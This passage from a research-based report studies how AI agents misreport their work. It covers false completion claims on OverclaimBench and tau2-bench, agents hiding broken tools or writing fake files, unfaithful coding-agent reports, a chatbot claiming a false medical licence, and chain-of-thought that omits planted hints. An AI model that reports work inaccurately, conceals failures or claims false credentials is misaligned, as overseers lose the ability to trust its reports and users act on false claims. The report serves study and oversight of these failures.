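The judge did not assess what the reports on complete runs claimed, so the 47% figure assumes that all of them claimed completeness. That is the most favourable assumption possible, so 47% is the highest the figure could be. If only 80% of those reports had claimed completeness, it would be 42%. If fewer than 52.8% had, the claim would be more common after incomplete reviews than after complete ones, and reading it should lower the manager's estimate of the chance that the review was complete.

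A report that simply mentions no gap is weaker evidence of a complete review. If agents that complete the review never report a gap, 988 reports mention none, and 366 of those follow a complete review. This raises the probability that the review was complete from 32% to 37%.

The same calculation gives very different upper limits for individual models. An explicit claim from Claude Sonnet 5 raises the probability that its review was complete from 25% to at most 34%, while one from Grok-4.6 raises it from 18% to at most 69%. The true figure for Grok-4.6 is probably lower, because a model that seldom makes explicit claims after incomplete reviews may also seldom make them after complete ones.

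The manager should not use the starting figure of 32% in her own calculation. OverclaimBench has only five tasks, and its designers made them demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably elicit the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by running Claude Opus on them, which may have biased the results against that model or its vendor. If her agent completes 60% of its reviews, a likelihood ratio of 1.9 would raise her estimate to 74%, but the ratio may also differ on her files. A benchmark like this can show that agents misreport feasible work without pressure or broken tools, and can compare models on identical tasks, but it can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

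### Tasks that fail or cannot succeed

When a program can check the result of a task, researchers can compare an agent's claim with the outcome. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which agents from eight model families changed bookings, orders and accounts. A program checked whether each run left the system in the right state, and 1,730 did not. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent's closing message reported a completed action. In a typical case, the agent announces a refund that the database does not record.

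Advani sorted the closing messages by searching for set phrases, and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels. Another 361 messages were ambiguous. The share of failures that the agent presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, without any check of whether it had.

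Claims of success in these data are still usually true. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with such a claim, 93% of the claims were correct, compared with a success rate of 82% across all runs. The likelihood ratio of 2.8 is not much higher than in OverclaimBench, so the claims are more believable here mainly because the agents usually succeeded.

Agents presented 45% of their failures as successes in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. The customer may have caught failures before the conversation ended, or telecom failures may have been easier to recognise. Advani treats the benefit of independent checking as a hypothesis because only one of the three services allowed it.

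In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents perform chores in simulated apps and can record "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and Advani included only the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure. The share was highest on the easiest tasks (88.2%) and lowest on the hardest (70.1%). This fits poorly with the argument that agents make false claims because long, dull work takes more effort than reporting it done. On easy tasks, the agents that falsely recorded success had often stopped early, averaging 23 actions compared with 37 for those that recorded failure.

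Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, removed the possibility of success altogether. They gave eleven models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed, and an automated judge checked whether the final response disclosed the problem. Averaged across models:

- When the tool for reading a file was broken, agents answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of tasks.
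- When the file did not contain the information needed, they did so in 76.4%.
- When the file was unreadable but a similarly named one lay beside it, they used the substitute without saying so in 53.6%.
- When the task was to download a document that did not exist, they wrote a fake one and failed to disclose it in 45.0%.

The wording of the request strongly affected how often models concealed problems. In three models with high rates of concealment, an explicit instruction to avoid guessing and report problems reduced those rates from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice among listed options, also reduced concealment, in one case from 87.5% to 47.5%. An overseer who asks for a strict format should therefore probably include a way to report that the task failed.

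Every task was impossible, so every report of success was false, and there were no true reports to compare them with. The experiment shows how agents respond when something blocks them, but it provides neither a likelihood ratio nor an estimate of how often this happens in actual work.

The evidence also gives reason to be cautious about training as a remedy. GPT-5 disclosed the problem every time the document did not exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to mitigations described in OpenAI's documentation. Yet the same model concealed 62.5% of failures caused by a broken reading tool and 72.5% of those caused by a missing download tool. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of the reviews they could have completed but didn't.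 Neither study tested the training directly, but together they suggest that a model that is honest about one kind of obstacle may not be honest about others.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Field studies observe ordinary work without controlling the task. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, then discarded poorly supported cases in a second pass, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 and accepted 93%.

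The agent reported inaccurately in 22.58% of these episodes. That is a percentage of the problems developers raised, not of all sessions or reports. A false report that a developer believed would not be counted, because the log would contain no objection to it.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reporting grew as a share of all problems between February 2025 and April 2026. This is weak evidence that reports became less accurate. The overall rate of problems fell, so the share could have grown because agents improved faster at other things. Command-line agents, for which inaccurate reporting is a larger share of problems, also became more common in the data. The share rose for both command-line tools and code editors when the researchers analysed them separately, but neither increase was statistically significant.

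Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these annotated cases and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims into four categories, with some claims falling into more than one.

| Error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised the user all the findings, but the page still asked for 100 |
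| Misreporting observations | 13.3% | An agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without a test that isolated it |
| Misattributing evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed |

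These percentages describe errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Somebody who tries a broken feature soon learns that it doesn't work, but a wrong explanation of an old fault may never be noticed. The proportions of each kind of error could therefore be quite different among unnoticed errors.

To measure prevalence, the researchers drew a separate sample that did not depend on complaints. They selected 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report's claims with the preceding record, and another verified the judgments. Like Smyth and colleagues, they didn't have to infer what the agent intended.

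Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful just because it lacked a test. They left a claim unresolved if the records could not settle it but kept the report in the total, so the true share in the sample may be higher. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and the researchers do not offer the result as an estimate for the whole dataset, let alone for private company work.

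The closest figure from OverclaimBench is 55%, the share of all its runs that ended in a misleading report. But OverclaimBench measures only one kind of error, a hidden gap in coverage, in tasks designed to be demanding, while the field sample includes any unfaithful claim, even a wrong count, in whatever work the developers requested.

Most individual claims in the field sample were faithful. Based on the accuracy scores that Yang and colleagues published for their detector, about 480 of the 2,356 claims they could settle, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful. An average report contained nearly six claims that could be settled, so a manager still has more than a one-in-three chance of reading a report with at least one unfaithful claim.

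### The cost of sorting out a false claim

Yang and colleagues traced what followed in 286 of the challenged cases. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 recorded minutes of the agent responding or running tools. The median time was 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the pauses in which users read the answers and decided what to do next, so they understate how much time users spent.

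Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. The dissatisfaction persisted after the first complaint, appearing in 30.71% of later messages. Some of it probably reflected frustration with software that still did not work, since the researchers did not match the two groups on whether the software worked.

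These figures cover the costs of errors that users caught during the session. They would not include the loss in the release manager's calculation, which comes from a defect that reaches customers because she believed the report, so they are a poor guide to how much she should spend on checking.

### Detecting false claims from the record

An overseer could have software compare a report with the record before she reads the report. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this, using the model GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector picks out the checkable claims in a report, looks for support in the preceding record, guided by the four categories, and returns a judgment on each claim with the evidence and reasons. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same materials and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

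They scored both methods with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of target cases found). FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%. The main difference was in recall of unfaithful claims, which was 87.0% for FaithDetector and 59.7% for the simple request. Of the roughly 480 unfaithful claims, FaithDetector therefore missed about 63 and the simple request about 195. FaithDetector also raised fewer false alarms, around 42 compared with 78.

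In one case, FaithDetector correctly flagged a report that described a list as having "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more items only if the user pressed a button. One of its false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. It flagged the report because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed, but the human annotators accepted the inference.

The two methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the categories produced the improvement. The researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its score. They have not yet tested whether overseers make better decisions when they receive the detector's alarms.

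Advani tried a much cheaper method, a statistical classifier that learns which word patterns tend to accompany false success. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best automated judge, though half of its flags were false alarms. The classifier was considerably less accurate when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed its verdict in about 20% to 25% of cases. It may be useful for choosing which runs to inspect, but it responds to wording typical of failures and does not check whether a particular claim is true.

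### What developers and evaluators report

Developers have begun to measure misreporting by their own agents and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding use. They also cite METR's May 2026 report on frontier risks, which describes agents fabricating accomplishments or presenting them misleadingly, and cheating more on the hardest tasks.

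Some of the developers' results are far more encouraging than OverclaimBench's. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. The company Digital Applied (2026), describing the card for Fable 5, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, Fable 5 4.6% and Opus 4.8 3.7%. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 74% of the runs where its review was incomplete.

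The two results are compatible because the evaluations involve different kinds of failure. When a test fails, the record contains an error message that the model only has to repeat. An agent that doesn't open a file gets no such message, so it has to compare what it read with what the user asked it to read. Anthropic may have largely fixed the first problem without fixing the second, although neither evaluation was designed to check that explanation.

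Honesty can also vary with who asks for the false statement. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often complies when an operator uses standing instructions to ask it to assert something it knows to be false. That test does not cover work reports, but it is another reason not to infer a model's behaviour in one setting from its score in another. If a vendor tells the release manager that its agent rarely makes false claims, she should ask whether the test included work the agent had skipped without reporting it.

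## Experiments on titles, certificates and stated accuracy

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people chat with AI characters created by other users. The board alleges that one character, "Emilie", claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. Like the title "senior security reviewer" in the release manager's case, this was a claim about who was doing the work. Experiments can test how much such claims influence people, and how much a stated success rate still influences them once they have seen results.

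### The Pennsylvania case

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a chatbot named Emilie from many results. He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it allegedly replied: "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

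The state alleges that Emilie then claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with the British medical regulator. When asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times, but that figure doesn't measure how many people believed they were consulting a psychiatrist.

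A licence number is easier to check than a title because anyone can look it up in the state's register. But people who don't look it up can't tell a false number from a real one, and a false number may make the claim more convincing to them.

Some other chatbots also claim false credentials. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test in which a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA gave chatbots hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five companion and role-playing sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test. A character on Replika, one of the five sites, first recommended seeing a healthcare provider and gave a false number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. The reporter therefore knew why the character claimed to be a doctor,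 but someone who opens a ready-made doctor character on another site has not seen the instructions behind it.

Character Technologies declined to discuss the lawsuit with Engadget for *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*, but a spokesperson said that the characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues in part that a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. The board may not need to show that anyone relied on it, because Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured a particular person. The dispute will therefore probably depend more on whether a fictional character with a disclaimer can hold itself out as a doctor than on whether users believed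 it.

Governor Josh Shapiro's administration is seeking a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. Holland & Knight, in *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a legal review dated 9 November, described the suit as the first of its kind by a state medical board and mentioned no ruling.

By then the company was in bankruptcy, having filed on 12 October to sell itself under court supervision, as it announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so it need not stop Pennsylvania's case. An investment-backed company won the auction for the app with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).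 The sale still needed a judge's approval. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the state attorneys general opposing the sale asked to delay the following week's hearing by seven days. One of the states' earlier conditions for any buyer was the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

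### What the laws restrict

Pennsylvania is applying a law written for people, while other states have passed or proposed laws written for AI systems. These newer laws differ in what they restrict.

| Law | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | Practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence |
| California's AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Wording in an AI system's advertising or functions that implies a licensed person is providing the care or advice |
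| California's AB 1979, signed in 2026 | AI systems performing licensed clinical functions independently |
| Laws passed in 2026 in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont | AI therapy chatbots |
| New York's S7263A, passed by the state Senate in May 2026 but not yet law when Dechert described it | Chatbot operators using a notice that the system is not human to avoid liability |

AB 489 is the closest to the Pennsylvania allegations. California already prohibited unlicensed people from using certain professional titles, and AB 489 makes those prohibitions enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI systems. The law would apply to a chatbot that implied its advice came from a licensed doctor, even if the advice was sound, but not to one that gave bad advice without using a professional title.

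The New York bill addresses the defence Character Technologies has raised. Under the bill, operators could not escape liability by telling users they were talking to a non-human system, and violations could cost up to $15,000 a day.

Utah, by contrast, allows a few AI systems to do clinical work if their results justify it. In one pilot, a system run by Nolla Health scores photographs of faces and prescribes acne creams. According to Holland & Knight, physicians review every prescription in the first phase and at least 10% in the last. To advance, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", the conditions that should halt a prescription. The pilot agreement doesn't license the AI, so even in Utah a chatbot's claim to hold a medical licence would be false.

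Utah's physicians are measuring observed accuracy, the success rate an overseer sees when the system's answers are checked. The approach has the limits of any track record, and the system can agree with a physician and still be wrong, because both can make the same mistake.

### Titles on health advice

Laws against false titles are most useful if titles influence people. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, used an online experiment with 1,502 US adults to test whether titles do. Each participant read three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The topics were eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, going to an emergency room with chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility.

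The researchers told a third of the participants that the advice came from a licensed nurse answering through a patient portal. Another third read that it came from an "AI nurse", a system custom-trained on medical data to simulate a health professional. The rest read that it came from ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

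| Average rating | Licensed nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations. The human nurse scored higher than the AI nurse on every measure. The gap was 0.58 standard deviations for competence, a moderate difference relative to how much ratings varied between people, and 0.50 for benevolence.

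The gap was much smaller when participants judged whether the patient should follow the advice. After allowing for the other factors in the experiment, the source of the advice accounted for about 3% of the variation in credibility ratings and 1% of the variation in these judgments. Participants who thought less of an AI source still tended to recommend its advice.

The AI nurse's title gave it no measurable advantage over ChatGPT, and its advice scored 0.08 points lower for credibility. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference is roughly between 0.22 points in ChatGPT's favour and 0.06 points in the AI nurse's. Even a 0.06-point advantage would be far smaller than the 0.40-point gap between the AI nurse and the human nurse, so the null result probably isn't just due to the experiment being too small.

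That doesn't show that specialised titles have no effect, because "ChatGPT" is a label too. Landrum and colleagues suggest that its familiarity may have compensated for the lack of a medical title, or that people already consider general-purpose systems competent in medicine. Each participant also saw only one source, and a person choosing between an "AI nurse" and a general chatbot might care more about the difference. To isolate the effect of a title, researchers would need to describe the same unfamiliar system with and without it.

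The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Half of the participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. The surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility. The gap was 0.20 points for the cholesterol question and 0.48 for chest pain, so people were warier of surprising advice when more was at stake. Surprise also explained about 5% of the variation in participants' judgments of whether the patient should follow the advice, compared with 1% for the source.

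Participants could not check the advice because they had no patient to examine and no medical record to consult. They could only judge whether it sounded right, given what they already believed. Judging advice this way would favour a system that tells people what they expect to hear, which is a concern if developers train models on people's approval.

One group did respond to the AI nurse's title. People who were more sceptical of medicine, agreeing for instance that home remedies are often better than prescribed ones, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18). Their scepticism did not correlate significantly with how competent they rated ChatGPT or the human nurse. Landrum and colleagues suggest that these people want medical expertise from outside the medical profession, which the AI nurse appears to offer. The analysis was exploratory and the correlation is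 weak, but it suggests that a title with no average effect may still affect some people.

### What the health experiment leaves out

The participants were judging advice given to someone else, felt no chest pain themselves, and risked nothing by answering badly. A frightened patient might rely heavily on a reassuring title or might refuse to trust a machine at all, and we can't tell which from a written scenario. Landrum and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that an existing relationship with a clinician or an AI system could also change people's reactions.

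The researchers also removed anyone who failed to identify the source correctly when asked, so the remaining participants had all noticed the label. The effects may be smaller in a general population, because people who overlook the label can't be influenced by it.

Because all of the advice was accurate, even when it was surprising, the experiment can't measure overreliance, such as whether a title would lead people to accept bad advice. It can show that people gave the same advice less credit when it came from an AI system. If anything, a participant who rejected the AI's advice because of its source was underrelying on it.

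Unlike the AI sources, the nurse was human, held a licence and answered through a patient portal. The 0.40-point advantage could come from any of these differences. An unlicensed human adviser or a chatbot that claimed a licence would have helped to separate them.

The second comparison matters most for Emilie. The chatbot allegedly claimed a medical education, a career and a licence, as a human doctor would, rather than calling itself an "AI psychiatrist". A user who believed this might give its advice the credit that participants gave the human nurse. The experiment suggests that the title "AI nurse" has little effect when people know they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not show how much a chatbot could gain by passing for a licensed person, which is the situation AB 489 addresses.

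### Expert labels on political arguments

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

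The messages shifted participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. This held regardless of age, education, political party or experience with AI.

The human expert had no clear advantage here, although the human nurse did in the health experiment. One possible reason is that readers can weigh the argument in a policy message for themselves, while someone who receives a diagnosis has less to judge it by and may depend more on the person giving it. The experiments also differed because Landrum and colleagues asked directly about the credibility of a named source, which draws attention to the source, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether opinions changed.

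The result is relevant to Character Technologies' disclaimer defence in the Pennsylvania case, which relies on the assumption that users who know a character is fictional won't rely on what it says. People in this experiment knew that an AI system had written the message, and it still persuaded them. The experiment used policy arguments rather than medical conversations, and "an AI wrote this" is a weaker warning than "treat this as fiction". Still, the result shows that people can understand and believe a notice without discounting the content.

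The experiment can't show what effect the word "expert" had, because no group saw a message labelled simply as the work of an AI model. The AI nurse experiment also didn't test the same system without the title.

### Stated accuracy before and after seeing results

A vendor can also claim a success rate, such as "95% accurate". Unlike a title, this figure can be contradicted by results. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the founding experiment on how people combine a system's stated accuracy with its observed accuracy.

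In the first study, 1,994 participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates. For each date, a participant made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and then gave a final answer. After 20 dates, the participants learned how often they and the model had been right, then predicted 20 more. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%, but its observed accuracy over the first 20 dates was always 80%.

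The researchers asked people how much they trusted the model and measured how often they changed their prediction to match the model's. The second measure is close to the reliance level that Guo and colleagues defined. A higher stated accuracy increased both trust and switching, but the effect shrank once participants had seen the model's results.

It was reasonable for some of the effect to remain, because 20 predictions are a small sample. A model that gets 16 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%. Someone told the accuracy was 90% could fairly conclude that the result was a little unlucky.

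The researchers then varied the observed accuracy, showing some participants a model that was right 55% of the time and others one that was always right. The stated accuracy lost nearly all its influence on trust after the poor results, but still affected how much people trusted the model after the perfect ones.

To see whether this difference makes sense, suppose one person has heard that the model is 60% accurate and another has heard that it is 95% accurate. For each claim, the table gives the probability of three results if that claim is true.

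| Correct predictions out of 20 | If the true accuracy is 60% | If the true accuracy is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (55%) | 16% | About 1 in 5 million |
| 16 (80%) | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| 20 (100%) | About 1 in 27,000 | 36% |

Sixteen correct predictions hardly distinguish the two claims, with a likelihood ratio of less than 3. Eleven correct predictions rule out the 95% claim but are consistent with the 60% claim, so both people should end up with a low opinion of the model. Twenty correct predictions rule out the 60% claim, so both people should end up with a high opinion of the model, and the original claim should have little influence left.

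By this standard, participants responded sensibly to the poor results but gave too much weight to the claim after the perfect ones. One explanation is that a model that is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question is barely better than a coin toss, so there is little reason to follow it whatever its stated accuracy. After a perfect run, people still have to decide how far to trust the model on the next 20 dates. Someone who was told 60% may attribute the run to luck, while someone who was told 95% sees what they expected. People may also treat a failure as more informative than a success. These are interpretations, and the experiment did not test them against each other.

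An overstated accuracy therefore misleads an overseer for less time than one might expect, provided that the results are bad enough and the overseer sees them. The effect of an understatement may last longer, and overseers could keep underusing a system that a cautious vendor described modestly even after it performs well.

### When nobody provides the results

Participants in the speed-dating experiment learned the model's accuracy from a screen after 20 predictions. The release manager isn't shown an observed accuracy, so she has to check the work herself or pay somebody to do it. Until she does, the vendor's figure is the only one she has.

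Worse, she may mistake reports of the work for its results. In OverclaimBench, a manager who counted every report without an admitted gap as a success would have put the completion rate at 87%, when it was 32%. A vendor's claim of 90% would then seem to match her experience.

The main difference between the laboratory and ordinary delegation is that participants in the experiment were given a reliable score. Yin and colleagues showed that people revise their trust when they receive such a score, but not that they would look for one. The experiment also used a task in which every prediction eventually proved right or wrong. When a review reports no serious problems, a manager may not learn whether it was right until a customer finds a defect.

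In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and its confidence in individual predictions. Confidence affected how accurate people thought the model was. But stated and observed accuracy generally had a larger effect on whether people followed its predictions and how much they reported trusting it, especially after they had seen it perform. The researchers described the experiment as exploratory, so the exact ranking of the indicators deserves less weight than the general pattern.

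### Explaining what a percentage means

People might misuse a stated accuracy because they don't understand percentages. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy Affect Human Reliance on the System*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tried to help by comparing an AI system's accuracy with something more familiar. Participants predicted loan outcomes with advice from the system.

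In the first study, with 281 people, the analogies did not lead to more appropriate reliance. An analogy works only if the reader knows the thing it refers to, so in a second study the researchers showed each of 248 people analogies from several fields. These did not lead to more appropriate reliance either.

The researchers suspect that participants relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own ability. If so, the analogies explained the system's accuracy when participants needed help judging their own. A person has to compare the two to decide whose judgment to follow.

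Suppose that an AI system judges 80% of loans correctly, a person judges 65% correctly, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The system alone is right in 28% of cases (0.80 × 0.35), and the person alone is right in 13% (0.20 × 0.65). The system is therefore right in 68% of their disagreements, so the person should follow it unless she has a specific reason not to.

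If she believes she is right 85% of the time, the same calculation leads her to expect the system to be right in only 41% of their disagreements, so she keeps her own answer. She makes the wrong choice even though she has understood "80% accurate" correctly. Feedback on her own accuracy might help more than a better explanation of the system's, although the two loan studies did not test this.

If a vendor tells the release manager that its agent finds 70% of serious defects, she needs to know what share her own team would find in the same time. Without that figure, she may reject an agent that would outperform her team or accept one that wouldn't.

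### From one task to another

In the speed-dating and loan experiments, the information people had about a system concerned the task they were judging it on. Overseers often have to judge a system on a task other than the one they have information about. For example, a manager who has seen an agent write good tests may have to decide whether it can review a payments service.

Research on robots suggests that people carry trust from one task to another selectively. Soh and colleagues (2018), in *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks*, let people watch a robot doing household tasks or a simulated car driving and parking, and asked how far they would trust it with other tasks. How much trust carried over depended on how similar and how difficult the tasks seemed, and on how the robot had performed.

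Judging people on a new task by their record on a similar one is reasonable, because skills that look alike to us tend to occur together, but it is riskier with language models. For example, a manager who had seen GPT-5 reliably disclose missing documents would not have expected it to conceal broken tools as often as it did. When a manager knows only that two tasks look alike, a few checks on the new task are better evidence of how the model will handle it than a long record on the old one.

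### Credulity and discounting

One reading of this evidence is that people are credulous. They trusted a model more when they were told a higher accuracy figure, before they could test it. The figure still influenced their trust somewhat after a perfect run that should have made it irrelevant. In the health experiment, participants rated all three sources above the midpoint for competence and benevolence after reading a few short conversations.

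Alternatively, people may discount AI sources whatever their title. Participants gave identical advice less credit when it came from an AI system, and calling the system a nurse did not help. People in the loan studies relied too little on a system that could have improved their decisions.

The two readings can both be true, because a person can discount an AI system relative to another source and still be credulous, trusting it more than the evidence supports. For example, someone can rate the system below a nurse but still trust it too much if it is much worse than the nurse. In the health experiment, every source gave equally good advice, so the discount was a mistake. With a less reliable system, the same discount might have been too small.

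The evidence suggests that people who know they are dealing with an AI system give little extra credit to a specialised title, though neither experiment included an otherwise identical system without the title. The words "senior security reviewer" are therefore probably less likely to mislead the release manager than a report that sounds plausible and matches what she expected to read.

Stated accuracy deserves more caution because it influenced what people did as well as what they thought of the source. Relying on the figure is reasonable when it comes from a sound test on similar work, and people in these experiments had no particular reason to suspect the researchers of lying. Vendors, however, have an interest in reporting a high number. A manager who wants to use such a figure should ask who measured it and on what tasks, then write down how many good results she would expect in her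 own first 20 checks if it were true. If the figure is 95%, she should expect about 19, and she would see 16 or fewer less than 2% of the time.

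## Experiments on stated reasoning and confidence

Along with its verdict, an agent may give the release manager its reasons and a number for how confident it is. She needs to know whether the reasons reflect how the agent reached the verdict, and whether reading them helps her decide what to accept. These questions can have different answers, because a valid proof establishes its theorem even if the model found the result some other way. A faithful account of the model's reasoning may also describe a mistake.

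Suppose a comment at the top of one payments file reads "approved by the security team". The agent passes the file and gives several plausible reasons, all about the code. If it would have failed the file without the comment, its explanation omits the deciding factor. The manager can't tell this from the explanation, but she could delete the comment, rerun the review and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers test stated reasoning in much the same way.

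### Tests with planted hints

Many current models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the factors that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the usual test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to questions, such as a supposed expert's suggested answer. These features shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them.

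Young ran a version of the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered a question as written, then answered it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the answer changed to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The score is:

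faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Chen and colleagues had used the same kinds of hint in 2025. According to Young, they found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

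Young's rates are higher, averaging 69.7% and ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model, so the higher rates don't show that models have become more faithful.

The result also depends heavily on how researchers score the reasoning. Young scored the same answers a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and sending unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

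| Hint | Faithfulness rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithfulness rate, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer earlier" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counted any mention of what the professor believes, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on that belief. A model can mention the professor and then present the conclusion as its own, which probably explains much of the gap in the second row. The choice of method also changes which model ranks highest, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh under the phrase search and first under Claude Sonnet 4's judgments.

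It can also be hard to tell whether a hint influenced an answer. A model that is unsure between two options may switch because of any change in the wording, in which case it has no reason to mention the hint in its reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

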